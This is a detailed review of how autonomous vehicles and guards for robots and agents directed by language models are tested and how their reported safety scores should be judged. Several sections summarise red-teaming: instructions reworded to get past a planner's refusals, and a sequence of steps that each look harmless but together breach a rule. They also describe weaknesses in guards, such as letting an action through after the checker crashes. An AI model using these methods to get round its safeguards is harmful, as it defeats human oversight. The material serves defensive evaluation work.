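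Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and gives the network nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed the moments without a meaningful risk of a crash and joined the rest together. In a preliminary experiment, in which the network only had to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data made no progress, while one trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to raise the crash rate.

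They measured the saving by counting the runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30% at 90% confidence. Plain sampling needs about 30/p runs, where p is the crash rate. For a simulated vehicle that crashed in 1.58 of every 10 million short highway trips, that is about 190 million runs.

| Test by Feng and colleagues | Physical parts | Runs with ordinary traffic | Runs with trained traffic | Saving |
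|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | None | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | None | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout | None | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Highway test track | Car and road | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Urban test track | Car and road | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the tracks, a real Lincoln MKZ ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, and reacted to simulated traffic. The car's braking and steering were real, but its sensors had no other vehicles to detect. Nobody drove the 25 million tests that plain sampling would have required.

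In the simulated highway test, Feng and colleagues checked their estimate by also running 234 million trips in ordinary traffic, and the two crash rates agreed. The comparison also showed that one version of the training method produced many crashes during training but then underestimated the crash rate, much as the robot developer did by overlooking falls. Developers testing a new vehicle usually can't make this comparison, because they use the method to avoid running that many trips.

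The method also depends on its model of ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues call their estimate "unbiased" because it has the same expected value as one from that simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in more often than simulated ones, both estimates can be wrong by the same amount. The study varied other vehicles and the shape of the road, two of the six layers in a standard description of driving scenarios. It largely left out the others, including weather and temporary changes such as roadworks.

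Later work has turned the method into a more general test. *TeraSim* (2025) built it into a traffic simulator intended to uncover unknown hazards as well as estimate crash rates. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) made it the basis of a "driving intelligence test". A new version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), explains how the test handles mistakes about which moves are dangerous. The test mixes the selected vehicle's dangerous behaviour with its ordinary behaviour, much like the 10% mixture for the arm. This reduces the effect of a mistake, but the test can still miss a kind of crash that it rarely produces.

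### Sifakis's objection to simulated mileage

Joseph Sifakis, who won a Turing Award in 2007, thinks the driving industry lacks a coverage criterion, a way to show that its tests include all the dangerous situations. He considers this a more basic problem than the speed of testing. In *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, an interview published in October by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Xiao (2026) asked him about an unnamed American company's claim of 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. Sifakis dismissed the claim as technically meaningless and argued that without a coverage criterion, nobody has a scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe. He has a stake in the industry as an adviser to Caocao Mobility, a ride-hailing company that plans to have 100,000 robotaxis by 2030.

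Conventional software has such criteria. Testers can measure what share of a program's statements their tests have run, or whether the tests have taken both branches of every decision. Full coverage doesn't prove that the program is correct, but measuring coverage shows which parts are untested. Neural networks have no useful equivalent. Sifakis points out that activating every neuron doesn't mean covering every situation that matters for safety.

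Mileage is a poor substitute because a vehicle can cover long distances without facing a decision. Li, Sifakis and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a road as another car approaches at the same speed. The danger zone extends the same distance on either side of the merge point. If both cars keep their speed, they can collide only when their distances from the merge point differ by no more than twice that length. If the zone extends five metres on each side, a car that ignored other traffic completely would pass every test in which the difference was more than ten metres.

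Supporters of scenario-based testing reply that developers should count situations instead of miles. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) describes this as testing vehicles in representative and safety-critical situations rather than relying only on total mileage. Developers can cover road layouts by taking junctions from maps, studying accident reports, or building complex layouts from simple ones. For the movements of other vehicles, they can rank scenarios by difficulty and concentrate on the hardest.

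Li and colleagues show how this could produce an actual coverage figure. In their simplest scenarios, the tested car has to cross or join a priority road. Another car is approaching on that road, and a third has stopped beyond the junction. Suppose the tested car needs T seconds to reach the junction and arrives there at speed v. The hardest scenario that it can still pass by going first has the approaching car at

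T × the speed limit

from the junction, and the stopped car at the tested car's braking distance from speed v. If the tested car passes this scenario, it should also pass every easier one, in which the other cars are farther away. The developer repeats the test for several starting speeds. Some scenarios between those speeds remain uncovered, and the coverage is the covered share of all the scenarios that the car could pass by going first.

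This calculation assumes that the driving system is consistent in two ways. A system that passes a hard scenario must also pass easier ones, which Li and colleagues call rationality. It must also behave the same way if a test starts halfway through a manoeuvre it has already completed successfully, which they call determinacy. Of the eight open driving systems they tested, five failed the first requirement and all eight failed the second when accelerating. In one test, the Carla system crossed a junction safely from a starting speed of 5 metres per second. When the researchers restarted it from a point in that run, at 6.3 metres per second, it accelerated more slowly and collided with the approaching car.

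Their coverage figure is therefore not valid for any of the eight systems. It also covers only scenarios with a single conflict between two vehicles. In the interview, Xiao reports Sifakis's estimate that driving involves about 15 kinds of manoeuvre, and his view that developers can verify each kind separately but that combinations are harder to verify. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 possible sequences of two and 3,375 of three, not counting variations in speed, weather or other vehicles.

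Scenario-based testing answers part of the objection, because an outsider can check a list of tested situations for gaps, which a mileage figure doesn't allow. An assessor who reads the robot developer's list might notice that it includes no falls. But a score of 100% only means that the developer tested everything on the list. The list also leaves out how often each situation occurs, which is why *TeraSim* argues that predefined scenarios can't produce a reliable crash rate.

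The upper bound on the failure rate from random runs without failures doesn't need a coverage criterion, just as a poll doesn't need to reach every voter. Sifakis's objection therefore goes too far if it means that every safety claim needs one. The bound holds even if the agent is irrational in Li and colleagues' sense, because it doesn't assume that passing one scenario implies passing another. But it does require situations to occur about as often in simulation as in reality, and a mileage total isn't evidence that they do.

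Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles, so they would have about 19,000 crashes in 10 billion miles. If a vehicle drives that far in simulation without a crash, it could mean that the vehicle is thousands of times safer than a human driver, or that the simulated traffic rarely creates the situations in which people crash. Developers can check by putting a realistic model of a human driver into the same simulation. If that model hardly ever crashes either, the traffic is too easy. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* reports a related check, in which its simulated traffic produced a realistic crash rate and mix of crash types.

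## Do simulated runs show that a guard prevents unsafe actions?

A robot arm can complete 1,000 runs without striking anyone even if its guard does nothing, because the planner may never propose a dangerous motion. To test the guard, a developer has to set tasks that lead the agent towards unsafe actions, run them with and without the guard, and compare the violations. Several research groups have published such tests for agents directed by language models, and some report that their guard stopped every unsafe action.

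A simulated test of a guard is informative only if the guard could have failed it. Suppose a developer writes a rule against pouring water on laptops and then tests it by telling the robot to pour water on a laptop. The test may expose a bug in the rule's code, but it can't show how the guard handles a danger the developer never thought of.

### Rules written from the test cases

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small programming language for writing guard rules. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as an action the agent is about to take. The check is a list of conditions that must all be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement is what the guard then does: stop the agent, ask the user, make the language model reconsider, or carry out a substitute action. One rule for a household robot amounts to this:

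trigger: the robot is about to pour

check: the target is not on a list of things that may get wet

enforce: stop

If someone tells the robot to pour a mug of water onto a laptop, the guard lets it find the mug, fill it and carry it over, then stops it before it pours. Houseplants are on the list, so the robot can still water them.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested their household rules on SafeAgentBench, a collection of safe and hazardous tasks for a simulated robot. Without the guard, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. With the guard, it carried out 0% in all ten categories, while the share of safe tasks it completed fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. In one category, liquid and spill damage, the robot carried out 0% of the hazardous tasks even without the guard.

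The zeros are weak evidence about new hazards, because Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote the rules by hand from the risk descriptions in their test datasets. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous tasks, and the pouring rule alone stopped 96 of them. A hazard missing from those descriptions might have had no rule.

The claim of "100% compliance" for self-driving vehicles is based on eight scenarios in which a driving system had broken a traffic law, caused a collision or failed to finish its journey. Both the scenarios and the rules came from FixDrive, an earlier project on repairing such failures, so the rules were already fixes for the scenarios tested. Even if the eight scenarios had been a random sample, eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

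Wang, Poskitt and Sun report that the guard caught more than 90% of risky programs from an agent that writes and runs code. In their detailed counts, however, the agent tried to run code 422 times when given 750 risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs and let 58 run, mostly because they judged them harmless.

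A second experiment is more informative because it tested rules on cases that weren't used to write them. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules after receiving 10% of the risky cases as examples. On the remaining 90%, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some misses occurred because a rule protected only the files named in the examples, not similar ones. For driving, o1 received the traffic laws but no examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. In one failure, o1 applied a speed limit for fog and rain only to the fast lane.

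The household results need more care because Wang, Poskitt and Sun describe one figure in two ways. They report 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, but they also describe the 95.56% as the share of risky cases that the guard stopped. That share is normally called recall, while precision is the share of blocked tasks that were hazardous.

The paper seems to have swapped the two labels. The test included 225 hazardous tasks, and 215 out of 225 is 95.56%. No whole number of tasks out of 225 gives 70.96%, but 215 out of 303 does. The guard therefore seems to have stopped 215 hazardous tasks and 88 safe ones. If so, it missed only 4% of the hazards, but 29% of its interventions were unnecessary. If the labels are right, it missed 29% of the hazards. The paper's examples include both kinds of error. In one, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring into a complete ban, which would stop the robot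 from watering plants.

Even this experiment was not fully independent of the dataset, because the ten household guidelines that o1 used came from it.

Fixed rules can also miss dangers that depend on context or timing. *RoboSafe* (2025) gives the example of turning on a microwave, which is safe with food inside but dangerous with a metal fork. A hot stove becomes dangerous if nobody turns it off, even though no single action was wrong. The paper's guard uses a language model to write checks for the current situation. Its starting examples came from a training portion of SafeAgentBench, separate from the test portion. The guard reduced risky outcomes by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives.

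*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the AgentSpec group, criticises the group's own approach on similar grounds. It argues that rule-based guards often react only when a violation is imminent or has already happened. Its monitor learns from recorded runs how likely each situation is to end in a violation, and intervenes when the risk is too high. On household tasks, one setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the robot still completed 80% as many tasks as before. A stricter setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion further.

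An independent test found a much smaller benefit from AgentSpec. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached six guards in turn to the same simulated robot and gave it SafeAgentBench tasks, altering the hazardous instructions to get them past the robot's safeguards. Nearly half of the altered tasks ended in a hazard without a guard, and about a third did with AgentSpec. The altered instructions made this a harder test, so the result doesn't contradict the original 0%, but it does show that the 0% doesn't hold in general.

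### A detection rate set in advance

A simulation's settings can also determine a guard's score. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a guard that checks each action before it starts and monitors it while the robot carries it out. The monitoring is meant to catch problems that arise midway, such as a person walking up to a moving arm.

The guard was tested in 1,000 trials on a simulated arm with a mobile base. Each trial paired one of six robot skills with one of four environments, such as a relaxed simulation or a space shared with people. In half the trials, the robot attempted something it had no permission to do. The other half were split equally among six kinds of violation that occurred during an action, including excessive force and a person coming too close.

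The guard intercepted 96.2% of the unauthorized actions. The watcher detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during an action, but only 24.8% of those in which a person came too close.

The 61.3% results from detection probabilities that Qin and colleagues chose, so it doesn't measure how well the watcher recognises danger. When a violation occurs in the simulation, the program in effect draws a random number to decide whether the watcher detects it. They set the probability of detection at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for four equally common environments, which average 60%. They present the observed 61.3% as confirmation of this prediction.

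The figure for people has a similar origin. The watcher looks for people only in the environment marked as shared with them, which comes up in a quarter of the trials, and it detects them there with a probability of 90%. Multiplying the two gives 22.5%, close to the reported 24.8%. In a shared space such as a hospital, the watcher would therefore detect about nine in ten people rather than one in four, but only because the researchers set the probability at 90%.

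Qin and colleagues also compared their guard with imitations of two others, AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check actions only before they start. All three intercepted the same 96.2% of unauthorized actions because they used the same checking procedure. The imitations detected none of the later violations, and could not have detected any, because the researchers had modelled them without a watcher. The reported significance levels (p < 0.001) therefore add no evidence.

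Qin and colleagues anticipated the objection that their result was circular, so they gave all four environments the same detection probability and varied it from 0% to 100%. As it increased, detection rose and unsafe continuation (the robot carrying on after a violation) fell. They concluded that this was a genuine trade-off and that developers could choose the balance they wanted.

| Detection probability set | Violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Sum |
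|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| 40% | 31.8% | 47.8% | 79.6% |
| 60% | 46.9% | 32.7% | 79.6% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 18.6% | 96.4% |
| 100% | 96.4% | 0% | 96.4% |

The reply doesn't answer the objection. Up to a setting of 60%, the two results always add up to 79.6%, so they are two ways of reporting the same count. A trade-off also needs a drawback, and the obvious drawback of a sensitive watcher is false alarms, such as stopping the arm because of a shadow. The experiment didn't measure the watcher's false alarms, and on these figures 100% is the best setting. The exercise shows that the setting affects the output as it was programmed to.

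It also casts doubt on the 60% prediction. When every environment was set to 60%, the watcher detected 46.9% of violations, so the main experiment's result of 61.3% was close to the prediction partly by luck.

The sums also suggest that the simulation undercounts unsafe continuation. If the watcher detects nothing, all the violations should count as unsafe continuation, but only 79.6% do. The sum rises by 16.8 percentage points once the setting passes 70%, when the watcher begins to look for people. That increase is almost exactly one sixth, and people coming too close are one of the six kinds of violation. When the watcher ignores people, the simulation probably doesn't count it as unsafe for the arm to keep moving near them.

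This matters for the paper's main claim, that the guard reduced unsafe continuation from 100% to 22.2%. The watcher missed 38.7% of the violations in that experiment. The 16.5-point difference between these figures is probably mostly cases in which a person came too close, which is the most important danger for an arm working around people.

Other parts of the study could have come out differently. In one set of 1,000 trials, the checks before each action let through 17 of 507 unauthorized requests, including requests to use skills outside their permitted environments. The developers can now fix this gap. The checks took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases, though communication between programs on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds.

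*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), another paper with the same lead author, describes a similar result more carefully. In its experiment, a rule-based guard received 1,800 valid and invalid requests, blocked every invalid one and allowed every valid one. The paper calls this outcome "deterministic by construction" and explains that the experiment checks whether the guard implements its rules correctly. This makes readers less likely to mistake the 100% success rate for an estimate of how the guard would perform elsewhere.

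### RoboGuard's conflicting results

The original RoboGuard has received very different scores from different researchers. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for robots that use a language model to plan where to go and which objects to inspect. A designer first gives RoboGuard rules in ordinary language. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, avoid physically harming anyone, and stay out of hazardous areas.

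A second language model, which never sees the user's instruction, applies the rules to the robot's current map. It writes constraints in temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. For example,

G(¬goto(region 1))

means that the robot must never go to region 1. A conventional program then checks the proposed plan against the constraints and replaces any plan that breaks one.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that this last step always enforces the constraints it receives. RoboGuard can therefore fail only if the second language model writes the wrong constraints, for instance because it overlooks that a hammer can be used as a weapon. The experiments gave evidence of how often that happens, which nobody could have worked out from the design.

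The RoboGuard tests covered seven openly harmful behaviours, such as driving into a person or blocking an emergency exit. Ten wordings of each behaviour, in three kinds of simulated surroundings, gave 210 tests for each method of getting past the planner's own refusals. With the most effective method prepared in advance, the planner complied in 92.3% of tests without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The simulation varied the objects and places on the robot's map, so these figures are rates of unsafe plans, not collisions.

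Ravichandran and colleagues repeated the experiment on a physical wheeled robot with 35 harmful instructions. Without RoboGuard all 35 attacks succeeded, and with it none did. The robot also completed all ten safe tasks. The 35 instructions were five wordings of each of the seven behaviours, so the attempts may not be independent. The upper bound on RoboGuard's failure rate is 8% if they are, and 35% if all the wordings of a behaviour succeed or fail together. They think RoboGuard did better on the physical robot because they could create harder situations in simulation.

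Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite result in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*. In their tests on 30 hazardous household scenarios, RoboGuard authorized 28, while their own guard, SafeGate, authorized none.

The scenarios explain most of the difference. Ravichandran and colleagues tested cases where the underlying instruction asks for something plainly harmful, while Obi and colleagues used instructions that sound ordinary but can still lead to harm. In ten of their scenarios, the instruction omits essential information, such as what is in a bottle the robot is told to bring someone. In another ten, the robot finishes the task safely but leaves a hazard behind. In the last ten, the action, the object and the surroundings are dangerous only in combination. RoboGuard authorized every task in the first two groups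 and eight of the ten in the last. It checks plans against rules and has no option to ask for missing information, such as the contents of the bottle.

The researchers also counted different things:

| Test of RoboGuard | Instructions | What counted as a failure | Without a guard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues, simulated maps | Openly harmful, reworded to get past refusals | Attack succeeded | 92% | 2.3% |
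| Ravichandran and colleagues, physical robot | Same kind, 35 attempts | Attack succeeded | 100% | 0% |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, simulated home | Hazardous household tasks, altered to get past safeguards | Task ended in a hazard | About 48% | About 24% |
| Obi and colleagues, written commands | 100 unsafe commands | Guard authorized the command | Not reported | 39% |
| Obi and colleagues, simulated home | 30 ordinary-sounding requests with hidden hazards | Guard authorized the task | Not reported | 93% |

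All of these results can be correct, because a guard's failure rate, like the arm's, is meaningful only for a given distribution of scenarios. A hospital that mainly fears sabotage would learn most from the first two rows, while one that expects staff to give hurried, incomplete instructions would learn more from the last.

RoboGuard's score also depends on its rules. In another experiment, Ravichandran and colleagues gave it rules for disaster response, including one against obstructing first responders, and 2.5% of attacks succeeded. A designer could also add household rules, but new rules wouldn't enable RoboGuard to ask questions.

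### SafeGate's 0 of 30

SafeGate uses a language model to list the hazards in a command and any important missing information. A fixed procedure then authorizes the command, rejects it, or defers it, usually by asking the user a question. If SafeGate authorizes the command, it also writes conditions the robot must satisfy while carrying it out.

All 30 scenarios in the simulated home were hazardous, and deferring a task counted as blocking it, so a guard that refused or questioned every command would also have allowed unsafe actions in 0 out of 30 scenarios.

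Obi and colleagues provide better evidence in a separate test on about 230 written commands, which included safe ones. SafeGate authorized none of the 100 unsafe commands and 93% of the safe ones. GPT-4o, given only a written prompt, also authorized none of the unsafe commands, but it deferred 48% of the safe ones. SafeGate's advantage over a plain language model was therefore that it authorized more of the safe commands.

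The three groups of scenarios in the simulated home also match the way SafeGate works. SafeGate lists missing information, has a hazard category for harmful consequences, and examines the command together with the surroundings and the user. Obi and colleagues designed both the guard and the test, so the test concentrates on problems they built SafeGate to notice. This is a milder version of the problem with AgentSpec's rules, because a language model still had to recognise the hazard in each scenario.

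SafeGate may handle missing information less well than its perfect score suggests. In the larger test, it deferred only 28% of the ambiguous commands for which the correct response was to ask for more information. Obi and colleagues interpret this as selectiveness, because SafeGate could resolve some of the ambiguity by itself, but by their own standard it should have asked about all of these commands.

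The simulator played no part in SafeGate's perfect score, because rejected and deferred tasks never ran in it. Obi and colleagues define "crash rate" as the share of executed tasks that crash the simulator. SafeGate executed no tasks, so it has no crash rate under that definition. In the results, however, they use the term for the share of hazardous tasks that a guard authorized. RoboGuard's 28 authorizations are therefore failures to block a command, and the paper doesn't report how many would have hurt anyone.

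SafeGate was also tested on a physical robot, including the conditions it enforces during a task, but the paper reports only that it worked well and gives no counts of successes or failures. For the 30 simulated scenarios, the usual formula would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, but that bound would apply only to scenarios drawn at random from the same source.

### Comparisons and working mechanisms

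The absolute rates depend heavily on the scenarios, but these tests can still show which of two designs does better under the same conditions. Wang, Wang and colleagues kept the robot, the tasks and the simulator the same and changed only the guard. They found that giving two of the guards a camera image as well as text made them worse, which a developer might not have expected. With one of these guards, which screened instructions before planning, the share of tasks that ended in a hazard rose from about 20% to 29%.

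Ravichandran and colleagues similarly compared two versions of RoboGuard. In simulated office buildings, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the second language model reasoned step by step before writing its constraints, and 12.8% succeeded without that reasoning. Both versions faced the same harmful behaviours, so this is good evidence that the reasoning helped on tasks of this kind.

Even a comparison under shared conditions can overstate a guard's effect. In the tests by Wang, Wang and colleagues, RoboGuard intervened in only about 18% of the hazardous tasks, but the share that ended in a hazard fell by about 24 percentage points, so its interventions can't account for the whole reduction. The rest may have come from the planner, a language model, proposing different plans in the two sets of runs. A developer can avoid this problem by recording the arm's proposed motions once and replaying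 them with and without the guard.

Simulated runs can also show that the guard works as a piece of software. If a simulated person steps in front of the arm and the guard stops the arm, then the trigger detected the event, the check read the right data, and the stop command arrived in time. The same test can measure the delay. Wang, Poskitt and Sun found that AgentSpec took about one millisecond to evaluate its conditions in household robot tasks that lasted almost ten seconds on average.

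Estimating how often the guard would miss a new danger requires a stricter test. Someone other than the developer should write the scenarios after the guard is finished, and should include safe tasks so that a guard can't succeed by blocking everything. The guard must also detect people from simulated sensor data instead of relying on a preset detection probability. If the dangerous motions in the test are a random sample of those the planner proposes, the 3/n rule also applies to the guard. Stopping 300 out of 300 would mean that it misses at most about 1% of such motions in the simulator.

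A developer can combine that figure with the rate at which the planner proposes dangerous motions. Suppose the planner proposes a dangerous motion in one errand out of 100 and the guard misses 1% of those motions. The simulated arm would then strike someone in one errand out of 10,000, or about once every 50 days at 200 errands a day.

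## When does a guard's design guarantee safety, and what is left to test?

An estimate that depends on how often the planner proposes dangerous motions needs redoing for every new language model. A guard that stops every dangerous motion would remove that dependence. The argument that a guard stops them all has four premises:

1. The rule captures the hazard, so any motion that would strike a person breaks the rule.
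2. The guard's picture of the world is true.
3. Every route to the effect passes through the guard.
4. The guard is correctly built and answers in time.

Therefore no violation occurs, whichever model does the planning.

If the arm does strike someone, at least one premise must have been false. This puts a limit on the failure rate:

probability of a strike ≤ sum of the probabilities that each premise fails

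*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to a guard with three layers. The inequality holds even if the failures are related. If each of the arm's four premises fails in at most one errand in 10,000, the arm strikes someone in at most four errands in 10,000. At 200 errands a day, that could still be one strike every twelve and a half days. A proof can reduce one of the four terms to zero, but it doesn't change the other three.

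| Premise | What a proof can cover | What simulation can test | What only the real system can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule captures the hazard | That obeying the rule prevents harm in a mathematical model | Whether harm occurs in runs that break no rule | Hazards that nobody put in the simulator |
| The picture is true | That the rule still works if errors stay below a stated size | The effect of errors and delays that the developer adds | How large the real errors are |
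| Every route passes through the guard | That a given software design has no other route | Whether the guard refuses the effect through each known tool | Extra connections, such as manual controls |
| The guard is correct and fast enough | That its code follows its specification | Whether its parts work together | Delays on the robot's own computer and network |

The choice of planner can still matter when the evidence for a premise is a measured rate, because that rate can change with the planner, even if the proof covers every possible proposal. For example, if a new language model often moves the arm around furniture so that it blocks its own camera, the guard's picture of the scene will be wrong more often than it was in the developer's tests.

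### From a hazard to a rule

Most safety rules start out in ordinary language, and a person or a program has to translate them into a form a computer can check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that language models often get this translation wrong. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

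Rules can also be accurate but incomplete. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a guard for an agent that should send the public parts of a private report to a colleague. The original rules required the message to be public and the address to be correct, but they didn't require the text to come from the report, so the agent could still send unrelated public text.

Danger can also build up when no single action is wrong, as with the stove left on. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm whose individual motions look reasonable but leave a little less clearance each time.

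Simulation can expose such gaps if the test measures harm independently of the guard. For example, a physics engine can record every contact between the arm and a person, whether or not the motion broke a rule. A test that counts only breaches of the guard's own rule can't show that the rule is wrong.

### An outdated picture

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection a guard loses when its information about obstacle positions is out of date in *Your Model Already Knows*. They gave a simulated robot arm household tasks and moved an obstacle while the arm worked. The guard was a filter that changed each proposed motion as little as possible to keep the gripper clear of obstacles. One version received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it, while another tracked objects at every step.

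| Task group, moving obstacle | Runs with a collision, no filter | Position fixed at the start | Position updated every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.5% | 62.0% | 29.0% |
| Object | 48.5% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Goal | 90.0% | 90.5% | 30.5% |
| Long | 82.0% | 80.5% | 34.0% |

In three of the four groups, the filter with the outdated position was about as bad as no filter. When the obstacle stayed still, the same filter had reduced collisions from between 64.5% and 95% of runs to between 4% and 36%. A developer who tested only with still obstacles would have missed the problem.

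The updated filter still allowed collisions in 14% to 34% of runs. Park and colleagues name perception errors as one cause. Another is that the filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow and upper arm can hit things.

Developers can design a guard to rely less on accurate sensing. *Modular Safety Guardrails* describes widening the safety margin where an object's position is uncertain, for example to 8 centimetres in one direction and 2 in another. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a safety test for language models that direct a humanoid robot, requires a protective stop whenever the camera disconnects. That rule does not cover a working camera that reports the wrong distance. A backup can also fail along with the guard. *Physical AI* warns that one sensing or timing fault can invalidate both the permission to move and the plan for stopping safely.

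### Complete mediation

Complete mediation, a classic principle of computer security, requires every route to a restricted effect to pass through the guard. Developers can easily think they have achieved it when they haven't. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a guard inside an operating system, withdraws an earlier claim of 100% mediation because a systematic count found routes without a check.

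The guard's position affects how hard this premise is to satisfy. According to *Kairos* (2026), a guard that receives an agent's tool calls can check only the actions the agent declares. *Kairos* instead isolates the agent and puts the guard at the boundary, which everything going in or out must cross. Shivakumar and colleagues showed the risk of relying on declarations. When they registered a tool with fewer effects than it had, their guard allowed a deletion that the tool's description didn't mention.

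A guard that checks the gripper's path doesn't cover every way the robot arm can hit someone. The elbow can swing out, or the base can turn while the arm is extended. A technician's handheld controller might also send commands directly to the motors. The developer can test the elbow and base movements in simulation, but will probably discover the controller's direct connection only by inspecting the real machine.

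### Proofs and deadlines

Proof is most useful for showing that a guard's code is correct. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote the core of their guard in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs, and proved properties of the functions that actually run. Their proofs still depend on the surrounding Python code passing on each call accurately, tools having only their declared effects, and calls arriving one at a time.

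A correct answer must also arrive in time. Park and colleagues' filter takes an average of 49.3 milliseconds per step, and the arm receives a command every 50 milliseconds, so a step only slightly slower than average would miss the deadline. They measured this time on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards, and a robot's onboard computer could be slower.

The developer also has to decide what happens when the guard can't settle a case. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) lets an action go ahead if the program checking it crashes. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent's last proposal through after three refusals in a row. These choices let an experiment continue, but they also mean the guard can't guarantee that no violation occurs.

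### A guard for medical evacuations

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence relevant to all four premises. It tests a guard on a simulated agent that plans military medical evacuations. The agent calls software tools to request clearances, choose landing zones and share patients' records, and the guard checks each call before it takes effect.

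The guard is meant to catch violations that result from several permitted actions. Suppose an aircraft with a protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. The agent obtains the marking, plans a route across the front line, edits the cargo list so that a note mentions ammunition, and then sends the aircraft across. Each step is acceptable by itself, but the last one completes the violation. To refuse that step, the guard must combine the aircraft's position, the earlier grant of the marking and the wording of the note.

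It does this with three checks. The spatial check searches a network of places, including landing zones and the computer systems that hold records, to find which places can be reached from which. This shows whether a landing zone is too close to a threat, or whether a patient's record could reach an organization that shouldn't have it. The temporal check covers what has already happened and when. For example, a launch requires a recent clearance, and an urgent patient must leave within an hour. The semantic check is for the meaning of text, such as whether a record that nobody has labelled as medical contains a patient's details. In this version it only searches for words on a fixed list, so it could miss details that are worded differently.

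Before allowing a call, the guard applies it to a copy of the simulated world, runs the checks on the result, and then undoes the change. The call takes effect only if the result is acceptable. The guard acts on the worst of the three verdicts. If the only evidence of a violation is a word from the list, the developer can choose whether the guard refuses the call or refers it to a person.

Kekatos and colleagues first wrote nine attacks by hand, all of which succeeded without the guard. Seven still succeeded against any single check, and three against the best pair. When the guard used all three checks and refused uncertain cases, it stopped all nine attacks and allowed all nine legitimate sequences. With only nine attacks, the 95% Wilson interval for the attack success rate is 0% to 29.9%. A second set of nine, about military supplies, gave the same result, but the researchers had deliberately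 copied the structure of the first set, so it adds little evidence about the rate.

A comparison guard, built in the style of AgentSpec, checked each call with no record of earlier ones. It missed six of the nine attacks and blocked three of the nine legitimate sequences.

They then generated 400 sequences for each subject by varying distances, timings, wording and other details. This exposed a defect that the handwritten tests had missed. Two parts of the guard looked up the same approval under different names, so it refused all 33 legitimate requests of one kind. The handwritten attack on that rule included no approval, so both lookups correctly found nothing. After the repair, the guard missed no attacks and refused no legitimate sequences. The interval for missed attacks extends up to 1.8%, which implies that about 210 of the 400 sequences were attacks. These attacks were all variations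 on seven patterns, so the 1.8% limit doesn't cover other kinds of attack.

The researchers also checked the guard's construction by giving its temporal rules to MonPoly, an established monitoring program. The guard and MonPoly found violations at the same six of 32 points in the medical sequences. The researchers made no such comparison for the spatial and semantic checks.

In the largest test, a simple planning program with no information about the rules ran 400 missions. It always chose the fastest option and revised its plan after a refusal.

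| 400 simulated missions | Without the guard | With the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Missions with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Missions that delivered the patient's record | 100% | 85.0% |

The guard refused at least one call in each of 308 missions, and the planner still found a permitted way to deliver the record in 248 of them. In the other 60, no permitted destination was within reach, so failing was the correct outcome.

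The 0.0% has a confidence interval with an upper end of 1.0%, but it mainly shows that the guard carries out its rules. The guard reads the simulated world directly, so it avoids the errors a camera can introduce. The delivery rate is more informative, because a guard with the same perfect safety record could have stopped far more missions. Kekatos and colleagues also tested a small language model as the planner, giving it hostile instructions. The planner reached a forbidden outcome in 6 of 12 runs without the guard and 0 of 12 with it, and the interval for the guarded runs extends up to 24.2%.

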